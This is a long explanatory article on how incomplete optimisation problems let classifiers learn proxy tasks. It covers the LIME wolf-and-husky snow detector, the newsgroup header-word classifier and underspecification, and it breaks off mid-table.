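# How an Incomplete Optimisation Problem Makes a Model's Predictions Unreliable: The Snow Detector and Other Proxy Tasks

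## What does it mean for an optimisation problem to be incomplete?

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises animals in photographs, people collect photographs, label each with the animal it shows, and run a procedure that searches a large set of candidate rules for the one that scores best at matching the labels. This search is an optimisation problem, and the rule it finds is the model.

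An optimisation problem is incomplete when it leaves out something the model's builders care about, so that nobody measures the error this causes. The builders want the model to perform one task, the intended task, but it may score equally well by performing a different one, called a proxy task. In a well-known example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) meant to tell wolves from huskies in fact detected snow. Such a model gives right answers as long as wolves appear on snow, and its test results don't show how it will perform when they don't.

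### Training and testing a classifier

The standard account, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out for university students, starts with a training set of *n* examples. Each example pairs an input *X*, here a photograph, with a label *Y*, here the word "wolf" or "husky". The builders also fix a set of possible models. Each model *h* takes an input and returns a label. Finally they choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a price on each kind of mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss of a model on the training set *S* is

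$$L_S(h) = \frac{\ell(h(X_1),Y_1) + \ell(h(X_2),Y_2) + \cdots + \ell(h(X_n),Y_n)}{n}$$

One mistake in ten photographs gives an error rate of 0.1. Training is the search for a model that makes this rate as small as possible.

The cost assigned to each kind of mistake can greatly change the best decision. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. If *p* is the probability of a fire, staying silent costs 3,000,000*p* on average and calling costs 2,000(1 − *p*), so the alarm should go off once *p* passes about 1 in 1,500. Under the one-or-zero loss, both mistakes count equally, and the alarm should stay silent until a fire is more likely than not. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold would be about 1 in 5,000. Sensor data alone cannot determine the threshold, however much is collected, because it depends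 on what the owner stands to lose.

A low average loss on the training set does not by itself show that a model will predict well on new inputs. For example, a rule that gives every input the label of the most similar training example always has zero loss on the training set, since each training example is most similar to itself, but its loss on new inputs is usually well above zero. Builders therefore use a held-out test, in which they keep some labelled examples out of training and compute the average loss on those. The textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that the formula stays the same and only the examples change.

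A test on held-out examples gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on new examples if the builders did not use the held-out examples to choose between models, and if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Seldin writes that the guarantees no longer hold when the source changes. Sometimes using the model causes that change. For example, past data can predict congestion on a network link, but if operators use the prediction to reroute traffic, the prediction stops being true.

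### What the average measures and what the builders want

The held-out test estimates an expected loss, which one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$$

where *p* stands for the source of the photographs. What the builders want is closer to

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(h,X)]$$

where *q* stands for the conditions the model meets in deployment, meaning its use after training, and *c* for everything its answers cost the people they affect. Builders can estimate the first quantity from their data. They mostly cannot estimate the second, because *q* lies in the future and nobody has a full list of what belongs in *c*.

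*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this gap in image classification. Designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but as a proxy they ask for the model that misclassifies the fewest images in a given set of training pairs. Often the proxy is good enough, and Rudner and Toner observe that many of the field's successes have come on tasks where such a proxy is easy to find.

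The proxy fails, for example, if every wolf in the collection stands on snow and every husky on grass. The rule "snow means wolf" and a rule that goes by the animal then both have an average loss of zero, in training and in the held-out test. Researchers call it underspecification when many models score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

### Why people ask for explanations

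A 2017 position paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, did much to popularise the idea that such problems are incomplete. In it, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked when a model needs to be interpretable, meaning that someone can explain it in terms a human understands. They argued that the need comes from incompleteness in how people formalise the problem.

People who build models want them to be not only accurate but also, for example, safe and non-discriminatory, and they often cannot express these further goals as numbers. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. A goal that cannot be quantified cannot be included in the loss or the held-out test, so incompleteness hinders both optimisation and evaluation. The remaining option, on this argument, is to examine the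 model's reasoning and judge whether it is sound by the standards that nobody managed to write down.

On this view, an explanation stands in for a missing measurement. In support, the paper notes that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised some of their criteria and then made rigorous progress without needing interpretability. A year earlier, Lipton (2016) had reached much the same conclusion in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by considering evaluation metrics. The usual metrics require only predictions and correct labels, so if people still ask for an interpretation once they have the score, they must want something that the score leaves out. Lipton gives the example of an employer who wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can typically optimise only productivity directly.

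*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this argument to evaluations whose objectives are underdefined. In these evaluations, looking inside a model can help show whether a good result reflects a general capability or a trick that works on one task.

An explanation will not necessarily reveal what is missing from an optimisation problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer explanations as only one of the ways to make such gaps visible.

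### Uncertainty is a different problem

Doshi-Velez and Kim use missile tracking to distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness. Engineers combine readings from several sensors to estimate the missile's position. The estimate is uncertain, but they can calculate how uncertain and plan around it. A small training set or a poor sensor adds variance, which statisticians can quantify. Incompleteness produces what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "unquantified bias", meaning that the answers are systematically off in some direction and the analysis doesn't measure the error.

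Fauriat (2026) takes the distinction further in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review whose prose the author says a language model generated. Analysts commonly recognise two kinds of uncertainty: variation they treat as irreducible, such as the fall of a die, and ignorance that more data would reduce. Fauriat adds uncertainty about whether the analyst picked the right variables and categories. Whatever lies outside the specification does not widen the error bars; in Fauriat's words, "it does not appear at all".

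Suppose a classifier labels 95 per cent of 1,000 held-out photographs correctly. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side. If the classifier gets the same result on 100,000 photographs from the same source, the interval shrinks to about 0.14 points. The estimate is ten times as precise, but the builders have learned nothing more about huskies on snow, because the collection has none.

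Fauriat regards a detector for unusual inputs as one more check inside the specification, and the husky on snow supports this view better than most examples. The training photographs contain plenty of snow and plenty of huskies, but never together, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects or scenery could easily accept such a photograph. Builders do discover such gaps, but only from outside the specification, through another observer or deliberate exploration.

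### Five kinds of incompleteness, and two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios, each missing something different. In scientific work the goal is knowledge, but nobody can define knowledge completely enough to write a loss for it, so researchers ask for explanations and try to turn those into knowledge. In safety, the problem lacks a complete list of bad outputs. A complex system has too many possible inputs for anyone to check every output, and its builders may be unable to flag all the bad ones.

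An optimisation problem can also be incomplete because ethical goals are hard to specify. A lender may want a "fair" classifier but be unable to encode fairness in full. Even builders who explicitly protect particular groups can miss biases they never considered. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, reproduced gender bias from the text used to make them. Their makers had not intended this and noticed it afterwards.

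Mismatched objectives are the scenario closest to the snow detector, because the system optimises a proxy for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol and ignore how likely patients are to stick to the treatment. The last scenario, trade-offs, fits the definition less neatly. Privacy and prediction quality may each have an exact definition, so neither objective is incomplete on its own. But the builders don't know how much of one to give up for the other, and they may have to decide case by case.

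The same paper exempts two kinds of system from the need for explanation. The first is a system whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and the second is one for a problem so thoroughly studied and validated in real use that people trust the system's decisions even though it is imperfect. Its examples are advertisement servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Neither exemption requires the optimisation problem to be complete, because the gap does little harm in the first case and people can rely on long experience to make up for it in the second.

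Both exemptions can therefore stop applying. The book chapter *Importance of Interpretability* imagines a man called Mike who predicts his friends' holiday destinations for fun. A wrong guess causes him some embarrassment, but if he builds a business on the same model, wrong guesses can cost money and a bias in the model can hurt customers. In *When do we need interpretability?*, a response to the paper, Peng (2017) made the general point that doing without interpretability is "fine…until it's not", because once something breaks, whoever has to repair the machine needs to know where the levers are.

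### Where the gap can lie

The parts of the optimisation problem offer a practical way to look for what is missing.

- Examples: an election forecast built on polls goes astray if fewer Republicans answer them, a worry that Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, discuss from their own forecasting work.
- Labels: Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on people it had already hired, as Rudner and Toner recount, so a high rating meant "resembles past hires" and the tool marked down résumés with the word "women's".
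- Loss: a car whose designers encode safe driving as always giving way may never turn at a busy junction, in an example from *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023).
- Constraints: a lender has a duty not to discriminate, but the loss counts only defaults, as in the loan case in *Importance of Interpretability*.
- Conditions of use: a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, and Lipton points out that using it for triage would take that treatment away.

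Labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they look like plain facts. Broderick and colleagues describe trials of microcredit (small loans in developing countries) in which researchers had to decide what counted as a benefit and how to measure it, including whether goats in rural Mexico were consumption or investment. Training on the resulting data fits a model to those decisions as if they were facts.

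Every written objective leaves something out, so an omission alone does not make a problem incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which a problem is incomplete if optimising the written criterion could select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. A loss that ignores the colour of the photograph's frame passes this test, but the imaginary wolf and husky collection fails it because a rule that ignores the animal can reach the lowest possible loss.

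### "The objective was fine, the data were bad"

An engineer might accept all this but deny that it applies to the snow detector. They might argue that counting wrong labels is a good loss for telling wolves from huskies, and that the builders just had a poor set of photographs.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. In some, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, which would lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. In others, the objective was correct, and the harm came from insufficient or poorly curated training data, or from a model too limited for the job. The snow detector's failure seems to be a case of bad training data.

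Training minimises the average error on one particular set of photographs, not on wolves and huskies in general. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the standard method, empirical risk minimisation, as the optimisation problem of finding the predictor in a given family that minimises the average loss on a given set of labelled points. Without that set there is nothing to minimise, and a different set may give a different best model even with the same loss. The photographs are therefore part of the optimisation problem, which can be incomplete even when the loss is correct.

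The test of infinite data gives the same result once we specify where the data come from. With infinitely many photographs from the original source, where wolves are always on snow, the snow rule would still have zero loss. Photographs of huskies on snow would reveal the rule's error, but collecting them would mean specifying something the builders had left out. Lipton likewise lists unrepresentative training data as one way a problem formulation differs from the real task, and Broderick and colleagues list the choice of data as the first step in turning a real-world goal into a mathematical one.

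The sorting by Amodei and colleagues remains useful for repairs, since a builder needs to know whether to collect new photographs or rewrite the loss. It also helps builders avoid blaming every failure on the specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them, because a trained system may not maximise the criterion its builders trained it on. For example, if a bug in the code scrambles the labels before they are displayed, the builders may have specified the problem well enough, and more photographs of huskies will not help.

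## What happened in the wolf and husky experiment?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a method for explaining the individual predictions of any classifier. To test whether LIME's explanations would help people notice that a classifier was bad, the researchers deliberately made a bad one, the snow detector. Many later accounts describe its flaw as an accident.

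### The pictures and the classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They passed each photograph through Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and trained their own model on the output of its first max-pooling layer rather than the raw pixels. A neural network processes a picture in stages, called layers, and a max-pooling layer shrinks the output of the previous stage by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

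On these numbers they trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{wolf} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_mx_m)}}$$

A neural network supplied the features, and a logistic regression was trained on them to separate wolves from huskies. Training set only the regression's weights *w* and constant *b*, so the many retellings that call the snow detector a neural network are only partly right.

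The choice of layer probably made snow easier to learn. The first layers of an image network mostly respond to edges, textures and colours, while later layers tend to respond to parts such as muzzles and ears. With only 20 pictures and far more features than that, a bright area along the bottom may well have been the most consistent difference between the wolf and husky pictures.

The classifier then labelled 60 more pictures. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The name "snow detector" is therefore slightly too narrow, since pale sand might also have led to a "wolf" prediction. The paper gives no accuracy score for the 60 pictures, so later claims that the classifier did well in testing have no figure to support them.

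### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time, and "model-agnostic" means that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. When the classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow as a wolf, LIME explains the mistake in five steps.

1. Cut the photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, called superpixels.
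2. Make many copies of the photograph and, in each copy, hide a random selection of patches by painting them grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Fit a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

In symbols, *x* is the original photograph and *f* the classifier's probability of "wolf". Each copy *z* has a matching list *z′* of ones and zeros, one entry per patch, with 1 for visible and 0 for grey. The explanation *g* is a weighted sum of that list. LIME looks for the explanation that solves

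$$\min_{g \in G}\;\bigl[\,L_x(g) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

where *G* is the set of allowed explanations and the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier near *x*:

$$L_x(g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to *K* patches by making Ω infinite for any that use more. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so they first select *K* patches with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those patches by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the full Inception network took around ten minutes.

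A small calculation shows why snow comes out on top. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what the weights settle to when LIME makes a great many copies. By default the software hides each patch with probability one half, makes 1,000 copies and displays the top five patches. If all copies count equally, the weight of patch *j* is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{patch } j \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

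Suppose the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when one large patch of snow is visible and 0.2 when that patch is greyed out, whatever else the picture shows. The average probability is 0.9 over copies with the snow and 0.55 over all copies. The snow gets a weight of 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.55 both over copies with the husky's face and over all copies, so the face gets a weight of zero.

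LIME's explanation also comes from solving an incomplete optimisation problem. The loss measures disagreement with the classifier on photographs with many patches greyed out, which nobody will give the classifier in real use.

### Where the highlighted patches can mislead

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained simple models to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words from each review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered to the models. They also noted that image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture, and that a linear explanation may fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the one being explained.

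A patch's weight also depends on how the software hides it. The 2016 paper describes painting patches grey, but the software that Garreau and Mardaoui studied fills each patch with its own average colour by default. They point out that a patch already close to that colour can then get a weight near zero even if the prediction depends on it. This could easily happen to a smooth stretch of snow, because filling it with its average colour leaves it white.

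The way the software divides the picture into patches also changes the explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a toy detector that responds only when every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of about 1, but if the shape is split across three patches, each gets about a quarter. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) found in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that the regions highlighted in biological images varied strongly with the method of division. Of the methods they tried, LIME's usual one agreed least with the regions a person had marked. That comparison is only a rough guide, because a model may use regions that no person would mark.

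The closest thing to a repeat of the snow experiment is van Busschbach's (2023) bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*. Van Busschbach rebuilt the experiment with new pictures because the original ones and many of the settings were not available. Van Busschbach trained a logistic regression on ten wolves with snow in the lower half of the picture and ten huskies without, using raw pixel colours instead of Inception's features. On ten test pictures with the same arrangement, the classifier got seven right, calling two huskies wolves and one wolf a husky. Ten pictures are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, but these errors show that it did not learn a clean snow rule, even though the training pictures were chosen to produce one.

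When this classifier predicted "wolf", LIME mostly highlighted snow. It also highlighted a wolf's brown leg, which led van Busschbach to recheck the collection and find a second accidental pattern. Most of the wolf pictures had some part of a brown wolf in about the same spot.

For a husky correctly labelled "husky", every patch got a weight of zero. The classifier predicts "husky" when there is no snow, and painting patches grey never adds snow, so every altered copy was also labelled "husky" and LIME had no differences in prediction to attribute to any patch. A user who checked only the husky predictions would have seen no sign that the classifier relied on snow. LIME also highlighted somewhat different patches when Van Busschbach changed the random seed or switched the fill from grey to black. The reliance on snow was obvious enough to show up despite this variation, but a subtler fault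 might not have been.

### What the students noticed

Ribeiro and colleagues used their snow detector in a study of 27 graduate students. They first showed the students ten of its predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right, but misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. Each student was asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, or the background, as something the model might be using.

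| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The paper acknowledges that its sample is small, which weakens the evidence for the fall in trust more than the evidence for the rise in mentions of snow. It reports only totals, not how many students changed their answers in each direction. Suppose that a student who changed an answer was equally likely to change it either way. If seven students lost trust and none gained it, the chance of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, would be about 1 in 64. But the same totals could also arise if all ten students who trusted the classifier stopped and three others started, and the chance of a split at least that lopsided is about 1 in 11. For the rise in mentions of snow, the chance is only about 1 in 400, even on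 the least favourable reading of the totals.

A larger sample would not fix the experiment's other weaknesses. Everyone saw the pictures twice, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from a second look or from guessing what the researchers were after. Trust in the bad classifier fell, as one would hope, but nobody was shown a good one, so this part of the study can't show whether explanations make people distrust bad models in particular or models in general.

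The task was also easier than real fault-finding. The students saw both of the classifier's errors, and both suggested that it was relying on snow, which may be why 12 students thought of snow before seeing any explanations. A builder whose held-out pictures all follow the pattern wouldn't see such errors. Snow is also easy to see and name, and the students knew enough about machine learning to be suspicious of backgrounds. Later studies directly addressed the harder question of whether explanations help people find faults that nobody has set up for them.

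The experiment shows that a standard training method can produce a classifier that ignores the animal when it is trained on a small collection of pictures in which snow and wolves always appear together. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the pictures to make it happen.

### How a planted fault became an accident

The accident version appeared early, in coverage of a talk about the work that Singh, one of the three authors, gave in July 2017. According to the report by UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, one of Singh's students had made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first", and Singh then showed that it was only recognising snow. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a notice on the website of the university's computer scientists, repeated the line about the student. Neither mentions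 that the authors had selected the pictures to produce this result, though Singh may well have explained it during the talk.

Guestrin, another co-author, has taught the example in a similar way. In the slides for a Stanford lecture, *AI Ethics* (Guestrin, 2022), he introduces it with the words "Train a neural network to predict wolf v. husky" and then warns that test accuracy may miss critical problems. He never writes in the slides that the fault was deliberate, though here too he may have said so aloud.

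Retellings further from the source change the details. *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents the case as a typical example of undesired bias and credits the network with "reasonable accuracy". *Clever Hans*, a web page on models that are right for the wrong reasons, names the classifier Iris and gives it thousands of test images and near-perfect accuracy. *Explainable AI* (2025), a school worksheet from FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg, swaps the animals, putting the huskies in snow and the wolves in the woods. This does no harm in a classroom exercise, but it misdescribes the experiment.

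*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* corrects one of these retellings, a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, by quoting the paper's statement that its authors "trained this bad classifier intentionally". The essay is mainly about an older story, in which a military neural network meant to find tanks learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. It collects contradictory versions going back decades and concludes that this probably never happened. The wolf and husky classifier did exist. However, neither story is evidence that careful engineers keep making this mistake by accident, though people use both to suggest it.

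### A fault that nobody planted

The same paper contains better evidence, which gets far less attention. It comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 1990s internet discussion groups that researchers had long used to compare text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a boundary between two classes, to tell messages in a group on Christianity from messages in a group on atheism by the words they contain. It scored 94.0 per cent on the held-out test.

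LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The held-out test could not expose this because its messages had the same pattern. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an article for general readers, reports that the word also appeared in almost 20 per cent of the test messages, and only twice under Christianity. That article uses a different kind of classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. It scored 92.4 per cent and relied on the same sort of word, so changing the learning method did not help.

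Word explanations are also easy to check. In an April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, Ribeiro took a message that the random forest classified as atheist with a probability of 0.57. LIME had given the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If the explanation was right, deleting both words should lower the probability by the sum of their weights, to about 0.31, and it did.

To test how well the support vector machine worked outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second version on messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

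| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that carried over to them. Anyone choosing by test score would still have picked it, gaining 5.4 points on the newsgroups and losing 11.7 on the web pages. With 1,638 pages, that loss is far too large to be sampling error.

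Header words explain only part of the drop, since the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. That loss came partly, perhaps, from misleading words that remained, such as the names of frequent posters, and partly from web pages being a different kind of writing. Any classifier trained on old newsgroup messages would probably lose some accuracy on them. But the change of material can't explain why the ranking reversed, because both classifiers were tested on the same pages.

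The fault was accidental, and people had missed it for years. Ribeiro and colleagues write that many researchers had "unwittingly published classifiers that would not generalize" on this task. They also cite an earlier study whose participants looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection without noticing the problem.

The researchers then tested explanations on people with no training in machine learning, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations covered at most six messages and used at most six words per message. The researchers ran this with 100 people for each combination of explanation method and message-selection method. Most people chose correctly in every version. They did best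 when the explanations came from LIME and the messages were selected so that their explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible. Unlike the snow experiment, this study compared a worse model with a better one.

In a final experiment, workers repaired the bad classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations for ten messages and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, producing 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and, with the better way of choosing messages, removed about 200 words on average.

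The workers could do this because "Posting" looks out of place to anyone reading an argument about God. If the atheists in these groups had happened to quote one book of the Bible far more often than the Christians did, that book's name would have been just as misleading, but a worker judging words by their meaning would probably have left it in.

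## Why can a test score not separate the animal from the snow?

The held-out test ranked the worse newsgroup classifier above the better one because its messages had the same misleading headers as the training messages. Any test drawn from the training source has this weakness. It measures how often a model is right on that source, and two models can be right equally often there while relying on different features.

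### Models that tie

Some models come within a small margin ε of the lowest expected loss that any candidate can reach on the training source *p*. Together they form the set

$$R_\varepsilon = \Bigl\{h \in H : L_p(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L_p(h') + \varepsilon\Bigr\}, \qquad L_p(h) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(h(X),Y)]$$

where *H* is the set of possible models. Researchers call it a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which defines the set by loss on the training examples instead, notes that listing all its members is generally intractable. Members can differ in which input features they use, a property that *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "decision-basis multiplicity".

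Testing on fresh data from *p* estimates this expected loss, so the expected scores of any two models in the set differ by at most ε, however much test data is used.

The snow rule scores the same as a perfect animal rule only when every wolf in the test set is on snow and no husky is. The two rules then agree on the label for every picture, so no metric computed from the labels can separate them.

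A particular test can still seem to rank models that are equally good on the source. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Only the random seed changed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test. Jordan also split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so almost all of the apparent difference was luck. When the test pictures came from a different source than the training pictures, however, the differences between runs were real.

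This kind of luck can also mislead people who compare methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical imaging methods whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. Under their formula, a method that leads by one point has about a 24 per cent chance of being no better, even with an unlimited test set. This figure may be too high, because their estimates of seed variation come from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases, and Jordan's result suggests that some of that variation was noise from the small tests. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less variation overall on larger tests, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

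### The snow rule in three places

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Take equal numbers of wolves and huskies, and a rule that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow. It is right about wolves on snow and huskies off snow, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of wolves on snow}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of huskies off snow})$$

| Source of the pictures | Wolves on snow | Huskies on snow | Snow rule's accuracy | Perfect animal rule's accuracy |
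|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed collection | 60% | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| Summer wolves and sled dogs | 40% | 90% | 25% | 100% |

The snow rule is about as accurate as a coin toss on the mixed collection and half as accurate as one on the last collection. If every husky stood on snow and no wolf did, the rule would always be wrong. A perfect score on the training source therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on other sources.

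Most real collections contain some exceptions to the pattern. Suppose that 2 per cent of the pictures from the training source break it. A test of 60 pictures, the number Ribeiro and colleagues used, then has a probability of 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent, of containing no exceptions. The builders would need 149 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Finding one exception may not help the builders much. On a very large test, the snow rule would score 98 per cent, and many builders would be pleased with that. More pictures from the same source bring more exceptions, but the average score stays the same. The snow rule gets every exception wrong, but this shows only if someone scores the exceptions separately.

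### When the snow rule wins outright

So far a perfect animal rule has been available and the snow rule has at best tied with it, which is called underspecification. Now suppose that the best available animal rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because some photographs are blurred or some huskies look very like wolves. The snow rule is never wrong on the original training source, and is wrong 2 per cent of the time if 2 per cent of pictures are exceptions, so it beats the animal rule in both cases. The best-scoring model then has to use the shortcut, which is called structural conflict.

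In this example, combining the two cues still gives a model no reason to use the animal. Suppose the animal rule's errors are unrelated to the snow rule's errors. The animal rule is wrong and the snow rule right in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9 per cent of pictures, and the reverse happens in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 per cent. The snow rule is therefore right in 72 per cent of disagreements. A model that has only the two rules' answers does best by following the snow rule every time, and more photographs from the same source would only confirm this.

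*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of structural conflict. A network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, in which case a model that ignored the ink could not have scored as well. But the model would be used on patients before any doctor had marked their lesions.

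If the snow rule and the animal rule tie on the held-out test, builders can insist on the animal rule without lowering the score, but in a structural conflict they have to accept a lower score to get a better model. The newsgroup classifiers look like a case of structural conflict, since removing the misleading words lowered the held-out score.

It is harder to say whether the snow detector's task was underspecified or in conflict, because that depends on the set of possible models as well as on the photographs. A perfect animal rule would have tied with the snow rule on pictures chosen the same way. But perhaps no weighting of the detector's early-layer features can reliably tell a husky's face from a wolf's. In that case, the snow rule scored best among the models its builders allowed, although it would only have tied in a larger set that included the perfect animal rule.

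### Equal fits to an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues made underspecification a common explanation for models that fail in deployment. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with the same test score. Nothing in the procedure favours the model that behaves as people want, so arbitrary details of training decide which one it returns.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and *D* separately.

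Suppose one disease has β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10, and another has β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Infections initially grow at 0.2 per day in both, so the early curves match. Without intervention, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted simulated early data and got equally good fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the starting guess for *D*. They had generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so neither noise nor a badly chosen family of models can explain the failure. To tell the fits apart, a forecaster needs outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

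### Changing only the seed

Nobody can write down the set of tied models for a large neural network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained the same network many times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show which features a model relies on. If the models behaved differently on these tests, the training procedure had not determined that behaviour.

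They used three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test scores parts of an ordinary test set separately, such as huskies on snow.
- A shifted test uses pictures from another source, or alters the existing ones, for example by blurring them.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and compares the answers, for example by showing the same husky on grass and then on snow.

A stratified test needs examples of the rare case, so it could not have exposed the snow rule in a collection with no huskies on snow. A contrastive test can create the missing case, but someone must first suspect that the model is relying on the background.

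In their largest image study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also took BiT, a bigger network already trained on 300 million images, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 separate times. They stress-tested the copies on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a separate collection showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

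| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
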